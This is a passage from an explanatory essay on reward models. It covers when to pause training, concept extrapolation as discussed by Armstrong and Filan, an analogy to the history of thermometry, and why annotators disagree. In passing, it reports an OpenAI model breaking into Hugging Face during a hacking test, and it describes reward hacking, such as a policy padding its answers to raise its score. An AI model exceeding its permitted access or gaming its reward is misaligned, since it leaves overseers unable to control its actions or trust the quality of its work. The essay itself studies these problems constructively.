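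Pausing earlier is justified if extreme disagreement becomes several times more common than it was among the starting policy's responses, or if a simple count moves far outside its range in the preference data. People should then read a sample before training continues. The change may be harmless, but if it isn't, the developer can return to the last good version and collect fresh labels there. Weakening the KL penalty to gain a higher score at this point would be a mistake, because it gives every remaining error more influence.

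The choice of rule for combining scores matters less than these checks. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, using five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. None reliably selected better answers than the plain mean. The mean selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did, and it overstated the quality of the selected answers much less. The policy solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed small differences between rules. A developer with no evidence of large, isolated errors can reasonably start with the mean and put the effort saved into outside judgements.

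When nobody can judge the responses, the developer can't use an independent check of their quality to decide when to stop training. The developer has to fix a limit in advance, for instance the largest KL divergence at which earlier policies still did well on similar tasks that people could check. Using that limit means assuming that the reward models' errors grow at the same rate on both kinds of task.

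## Choosing between the extrapolations that remain, and asking whether one is right

After all these checks, a developer may still have two reward models that give opposite answers. For example, if the more candid response was also the kinder one in every comparison people judged, two models could fit those comparisons equally well, one by rewarding candour and the other by rewarding kindness. When a user then asks for an opinion on a weak first novel, the first model would score a frank list of the book's faults higher, and the second would score encouragement higher. They would disagree even though both received the same text and neither is broken. Before choosing between them, the developer needs to know whether there is a right choice.

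### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop ACE, sees this as a central problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in another. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new model despite that breakdown. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that alignment depends on this ability.

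In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI trained on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as the low-scoring cases. The goals "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit that training. The second fits better because the reward came from videos, but a powerful AI that pursued it might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong believes, though he says he has not proved it, that an AI with a good model of the world would still find the first goal fairly easily, because human happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

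He proposes generating several candidate extensions of a concept and then choosing between them. He thinks the harder part is getting the right candidate onto the list. Once an AI has both videos and people as candidates, someone can simply tell it which was meant.

The list of candidates depends on the new data as well as the old. Armstrong describes training images that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. The useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit" if the new images pair a zero with a one, but they are different if the new images join the left half of one digit to the right half of another. A developer therefore can't list every way a reward might extend before seeing what the policy produces.

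Asking a person is one way to choose. Another is to act conservatively, by looking for an action that does reasonably well under every candidate. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an AI divides a budget of 100 between making people happy, which gets x, and making videos, which gets 100 − x. If videos are ten times cheaper to produce, the plain sum is

x + 10(100 − x)

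and it is highest when the whole budget goes to videos. The sum of logarithms is

log x + log 10(100 − x) = log 10 + log x + log(100 − x)

which is highest at x = 50. The price of videos only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the division.

Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero and can be negative, so a developer can't take their logarithms. The developer can instead use the probability that each response beats a fixed reference response. If two models give response A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, and both give response B 0.60, the average favours A (0.645 against 0.60). Adding the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, favours B (0.36 against 0.297).

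### Which candidates deserve a place

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, questioned whether the list of candidates could be kept manageable. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so almost every day differs from all earlier ones in at least that respect. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one once the chain reaches a certain length, and their past behaviour couldn't rule this out. Any concept could flip in this way at any time. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the possible extrapolations are endless, but said that far fewer are acceptable and that people can easily see the blockchain's length is irrelevant.

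Filan pointed out that a flipped candidate also defeats the conservative approach, because it never agrees with the original. Likewise, if one reward model gives a response probability p of beating the reference and the other gives 1 − p, the product p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5. The rule then selects a response that both models rate no better than the reference.

This could easily happen in practice, because D-BAT's shortcut of reversing preferences on new-looking text produces Filan's flipped candidate. Armstrong answered that the conservative mixture is a placeholder, and that a real reversal would leave traces in what people say or do. Without such traces, he would ignore the possibility of a reversal, as scientists ignore the possibility that emeralds will turn blue on some future date.

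Filan then asked why the average over all the candidates wouldn't be zero. If someone values human happiness at +1 today, tomorrow's value might be +1 under one candidate and −1 under another, which average to 0. Armstrong replied that odd departures from today's value cancel out, since for every candidate in which the value falls to 0 there is another in which it doubles to +2. Those two do average +1, but a candidate at −1 would have to be matched by one at +3 to give the same average. The result depends on how much weight each candidate gets in advance. Armstrong would base those weights partly on simplicity, partly on how other human values behave, and partly on people's preferences about how their own preferences should change.

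When Filan asked how a programmer would write this down, Armstrong suggested scoring the candidates on several criteria, including a rule against reversals for no reason. He accepted that programmers would build some of their own values into the criteria. A developer with a few reward models can work this way, reading the disputed pairs and discarding a model that reverses itself on new text. The approach leaves much more unsolved for an AI that has to extrapolate without help.

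Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for today's systems. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) wants an AI to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to human values, work out which features should determine the decision, and then make that decision and criticise it. When a reader of *Value generalisation 2* asked what the research would involve, he declined to share all the details. ACE generates candidate extrapolations but leaves the choice between them open.

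### What conformity and overlap would require

Chang's two criteria for extending a measurement, overlap and conformity, give the developer something more definite to test. For overlap, a reward model must agree with the old standard, which here is the comparisons people have already made. Since people often disagree with one another, the model should reasonably be expected to match a person's choices only about as often as another person does. The candour and kindness models both pass, because the comparisons never separated candour from kindness.

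Conformity assumes that a concept can already have meaning where nobody can yet measure it. NYU's notes on Chang defend this by separating a concept's meaning from any method of measuring it. Potters knew that a fiercer fire was hotter long before anyone could reliably measure a kiln's heat.

People know similar things about unfamiliar responses. They may be unable to grade a 50-page technical report, but they know that replacing one of its correct figures with a false one makes it worse. A developer can make such changes deliberately and check that the score falls:

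- Insert a fault that the novel does not have into a review of it.
- Put a paragraph of gibberish in the middle of a sound answer.
- Delete the step on which an argument depends.

The Nemotron model that gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle would have failed the second test. Such tests take little effort because people only have to judge the change, not the whole response.

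They also leave a lot undecided. Conformity rules out a water thermometer, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a slightly warmer bath can give a lower reading. But it doesn't decide between mercury and alcohol, which both expand throughout their shared range and agree at both fixed points, yet differ by six degrees in the middle. The candour and kindness models would likewise both penalise an invented fault in the novel, but disagree about whether to reward mentioning the real ones.

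### Whether there is a single right value

Regnault's test rested on the principle of single value, which implies that one bath can't have two temperatures. If two sound thermometers gave different readings in the same bath, physicists would look for a fault or a difference in their surroundings. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. He calls such assumptions ontological principles. People treat them as essential features of reality, but he accepts that they could be false and thinks people should try to improve them.

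Physicists have had to repair a similar principle before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts Albert Einstein's recognition that judging whether two distant events happen at the same time takes a different procedure from judging two events in one place. Two observers moving relative to each other can give different answers about distant events without either being mistaken. The question has a single answer once we specify the observer's motion.

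Similarly, a question about responses that has no single answer may have one once it specifies the user and the purpose. For example, a developer could replace "Which reply to the novelist is better?" with "Which reply would better help this writer revise the book before sending it to agents?" The reward r(x, y) then becomes r(x, y, u), where u describes the user and the purpose.

However, this repair makes Regnault's test impossible to fail if the developer may add a new condition after every disagreement, because no two judgements would then ever conflict. A condition should count only if the developer can state it in advance and use it to predict judgements of new responses.

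### Four positions on thermometers that disagree

NYU's notes list four attitudes to thermometers that disagree. The last column of the table applies each one to reward models, an analogy that is not part of Chang's account.

| Position | When thermometers differ | When reward models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Temperature is objective, and at most one type of thermometer reads it correctly | There is a fact about which response is better, and at most one model has it right |
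| Simple conventionalism | Any instrument can be the standard | The developer picks a model and calls its scores correct |
| Sophisticated conventionalism | The standard should be the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest | The standard should be the model that gives the simplest account of people's choices |
| Operationalism | Each type of thermometer defines its own concept | Quick ratings, expert reviews and sales figures each define their own kind of "good" |

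Rudnyi takes a position close to realism, arguing that a physical quantity is related to measurement but not reducible to it. A realist about preferences can explain why it is worth looking for errors in a reward model, but has to say what the fact that the model could get wrong consists of. That is easy if the question is what a particular group of people would choose, but much harder if it is what is good for them.

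Simple conventionalism settles every dispute, but it makes reward hacking impossible by definition. If the model's score is what "good" means, a policy that pads its answers to raise the score has improved them. Sophisticated conventionalism avoids this problem but relies on simplicity, which is a poor guide to preferences. For example, "longer is better" is a very simple account of many people's choices. In thermometry, simplicity could be judged by how a temperature scale affected the laws of heat, but no comparable laws of preference are known.

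Percy Bridgman, who originated operationalism, had a practical reason to worry about extending concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and he had to keep inventing new gauges because every known one broke down. His favourite example was length. A ruler can measure a goal post, but measuring the distance to a star takes light signals and a good deal of theory, so he held that these were different concepts. If two methods agreed in the range where both worked, he accepted this only as a "practical justification for retaining the same name", not as proof that they measured the same thing.

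The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines its concept, nobody can ask whether the method is valid. Carl Hempel complained that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, although it aims for a simple and unified account. Bridgman himself later admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

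His caution is still useful to a developer. Datasets record both a contractor's choice after five seconds and an expert's verdict after five hours as "preference". Noting which procedure produced each label takes little effort and lets the developer check whether the two agree before training one model on both. Hempel's objection applies if the developer divides the labels too finely, because a separate reward for every annotator, interface and time limit would be useless for new cases.

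### Kelvin's scale

Scientists eventually found a definition of temperature that didn't depend on mercury, alcohol or air. It came from the theory of heat engines, which take heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest to something cold.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that could run equally well in reverse. In the modern version, its working substance expands while absorbing heat Q₁ from a hot reservoir, then cools as it expands further without absorbing heat. A piston then compresses it while it releases heat Q₂ to a cold reservoir, and compresses it further, with no heat escaping, until it is back at its starting temperature.

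Carnot showed that the efficiency of such an engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance is inside. If one reversible engine were more efficient than another, it could drive the other backwards, and together they would move heat from cold to hot with nothing else powering them, which never happens.

NYU's notes on Chang describe how William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this result. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heats:

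T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If a reversible engine absorbs 400 joules from a hot bath and releases 300 joules to melting ice at 273.15 kelvin, the bath is at 273.15 × 400/300 = 364.2 kelvin, or about 91 °C. The result is the same whether the engine uses steam, air or any other substance.

Theory made the temperature scale independent of any substance, but people still had to choose which function of Carnot's result to call temperature. Thomson's earlier definition, from 1848, was also based on Carnot's engine, but it set the size of the degrees so that a unit of heat passing down through any one of them would yield the same work. He calculated that a bath would be at 53.3 on that scale when an air thermometer read 50 °C, and at 180.4 when it read 200 °C. After James Joule persuaded him that engines convert some of their heat into work, Thomson revised his theory and adopted a definition suggested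 by Joule's research. He found the new definition more convenient, and it stayed very close to the air thermometer.

They also had to connect the definition to a real instrument, since nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine. Thomson argued that an ideal gas thermometer would show absolute temperature exactly if all the heat the gas absorbed while expanding at constant temperature turned into work. Real gases are not quite ideal, so he and Joule measured the difference. They let gas flow through a narrow opening, which would leave an ideal gas at the same temperature but slightly cools a gas such as air. They used the amount of cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. It read 0.04 degrees too high at 40 degrees, 0.18 too low at 200, and 0.41 too low at 300.

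There was a circle in this, because measuring the cooling required a thermometer. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier later dealt with it by writing the gas law as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

Here p is pressure, v volume, R a constant and φ the departure from an ideal gas, while p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the temperature of melting ice. They used air-thermometer readings for T to calculate φ, then used φ to correct the thermometer. They could then repeat the process with the corrected readings. Near 200 °C, an error of 0.18 degrees in T changes φ by only about 0.1%, so the next correction is very small.

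Chang emphasises that the corrections have to keep shrinking, and that thermometers filled with different gases have to converge on the same scale. He also argues that true values "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization" (tying an abstract concept to things people can do), and so did not exist beforehand.

### What could do the same for reward

A standard for reward would have to be independent of any particular network, as Kelvin's scale is independent of any particular gas. Checkable outcomes come closest to such a standard. Whether a proof checker accepts a proof or a program passes its tests doesn't depend on which reward model scored the work. If two models disagree about a piece of code, running it may settle the disagreement.

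Outcomes like these cover only part of what people want. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, and no test shows whether a novelist needed the truth. The policy must also be unable to interfere with the check, just as Carnot's engine could not interfere with the measurement of its heat. A comment under *Value generalisation 2* cites a case in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of its hacking skills.

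Another possible standard is considered judgement, meaning what people would conclude with enough time and good information. It works well in ordinary cases, but *Value generalisation theory of change* explains why nobody can define it fully. People can't judge a future from a list of atom positions, so they need a summary, and whoever writes it has to decide what matters, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. Even the requirement that people judge free of pressure has exceptions, since a parent whose child is about to die wants to be told "do this now" rather than given time to reflect.

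Armstrong shows with a small example how much depends on the description. In an old story, Plato defines a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave the model Claude Fable 5 a version that described the chicken as a small, pale fellow, with Diogenes gripping him by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. A careful judge who saw only that description might have made the same mistake.

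Thermometrists also started without a perfect standard, and their method of repeated correction suggests a test. A developer could give people a minute to judge a set of disputed responses, then an hour, then a week with access to experts. If people reverse 20% of their verdicts after the hour and another 3% after the week, the corrections are shrinking. Separate panels should also move towards the same verdicts, just as the readings of different gas thermometers converge when corrected. If people reverse another 20% with every extension, or the panels' verdicts diverge, there may be no settled judgement to approach. None of the sources here reports running this test on reward models.

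Some questions may have no such standard. *Value generalisation 2* argues that an AI can test its picture of the world against the world, but has no equivalent way to test values. As Armstrong puts it, scientists could refine the concept of heat and abandon vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, but an AI told to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because it has found a better way to model brains.

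Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human value to discover. In the AXRP interview, he says the old idea of hot and cold was extended in two ways, to the temperature of physics and to the sensation that neuroscientists study, and that neither is wrong. He still thinks some extensions are better than others. His example is votes for women, which went beyond what the writers of "all men are created equal" intended but followed from what they wrote. People can recognise a good extension like this after the fact, but that helps a developer less than Kelvin's equation helps an experimenter, who can use it to work out beforehand what to measure.

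### Separating three causes of disagreement

Whether a disagreement between reward models has a right answer depends on its cause. One model may be wrong, for instance if nearly every writer wants the frank review and the model scores the encouraging one higher. The request may be ambiguous, since "Is it any good?" can ask for criticism or for reassurance. Or the request may be clear, but different writers may want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes label noise, preference ambiguity and the unusual outputs that a policy produces after training.

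A person may also have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual training method assumes everyone has a preference about each response, that the task captures it, and that combining people's answers recovers the truth. It argues that some answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the question helps to create, and some reflect no preference. Armstrong's suggestion of asking a person is weakest in this last case, because people will usually choose one of two responses whether they care or not.

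A developer can investigate by showing the disputed responses to a group of people, asking again later, and then asking with the purpose spelled out:

| Cause | What the answers look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Most people agree, and one model does not | Label more responses of this kind and retrain |
| Ambiguity | People divide, but agree once the purpose is clear | Ask the user what they want, or include the purpose in the prompt |
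| Different wants | People divide, and each gives the same answer again | Adapt to the user, or decide openly whose preference prevails |
| No settled preference | The same person gives different answers on different days | Leave the pair out of training |

Repeating the question matters because a single round of answers can't separate mistakes from real disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies the line between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset with three annotators per post, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean a real difference of standards or one careless reading.

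Annotators' mistakes and real differences of opinion can produce the same rate of disagreement. If everyone agrees about a post but each annotator answers wrongly by mistake 10% of the time, three annotators will split on 27% of such posts. Three randomly chosen annotators will split just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 10% of people hold the minority view. Asking the same people twice separates the two cases. If the disagreement comes only from mistakes, annotators will give the minority answer both times in 1% of cases, compared with 10% if the minority view is real.

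Some research deals with a milder kind of disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps subjective variation, such as when one annotator rates two responses good and normal while another rates them good and bad. Its model represents this variation by learning a probability distribution over grades. But both annotators in that example prefer the same response, so a wider distribution would not settle a conflict between people who want opposite things.

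Pooling everyone's answers into one reward hides that conflict. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the frank review and 40% always prefer the encouraging one. The pooled probability of choosing the frank review is 0.6, which a Bradley–Terry model fits with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The score difference would be the same if every annotator chose the frank review 60% of the time.

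Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the frank review by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A policy that initially gave the two kinds of review equally often would end up giving the frank one 98% of the time, although 40% of people wanted the other.

Recent work suggests that such conflicts are common. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries that found preferences about AI responses to be subjective and dependent on context. The paper argues that how developers combine answers determines which interpretations a model can learn from. The HateXplain paper suggests that averaging may make models overconfident where people disagree, but this is only a hypothesis for reward models, because the evidence covers one dataset and one family of language models.

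Developers can investigate these differences only if they keep each person's answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, first published only the average of five annotators' scores and later released the individual ones. It also cites an analysis showing that developers of major models had almost stopped describing their annotators after 2022. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether two reward models disagree because one is wrong or because they learned from different groups of people, as two accurate thermometers disagree when they are in different baths.

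When people do want different things, we can't choose between them by measuring better. Suppose we score two reviews relative to the same reference review. The frank review scores 4 with the 60% of people who like frankness and −1 with everyone else, while a gentler review that still mentions the main faults scores 1 with both groups. The frank review has the higher average, 2 against 1, but the gentler one scores higher with the less satisfied group, 1 against −1. This comparison also assumes that a point means the same to both groups, but a Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently people choose a response, not how much they care.

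LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is therefore partly a question of governance, of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. In the novelist's case, the developer can avoid most of the problem by letting the user choose the kind of review. Users can't each choose when a single policy sets what a chatbot tells everyone about a contested public question, so someone has to take responsibility for the rule that decides the policy.
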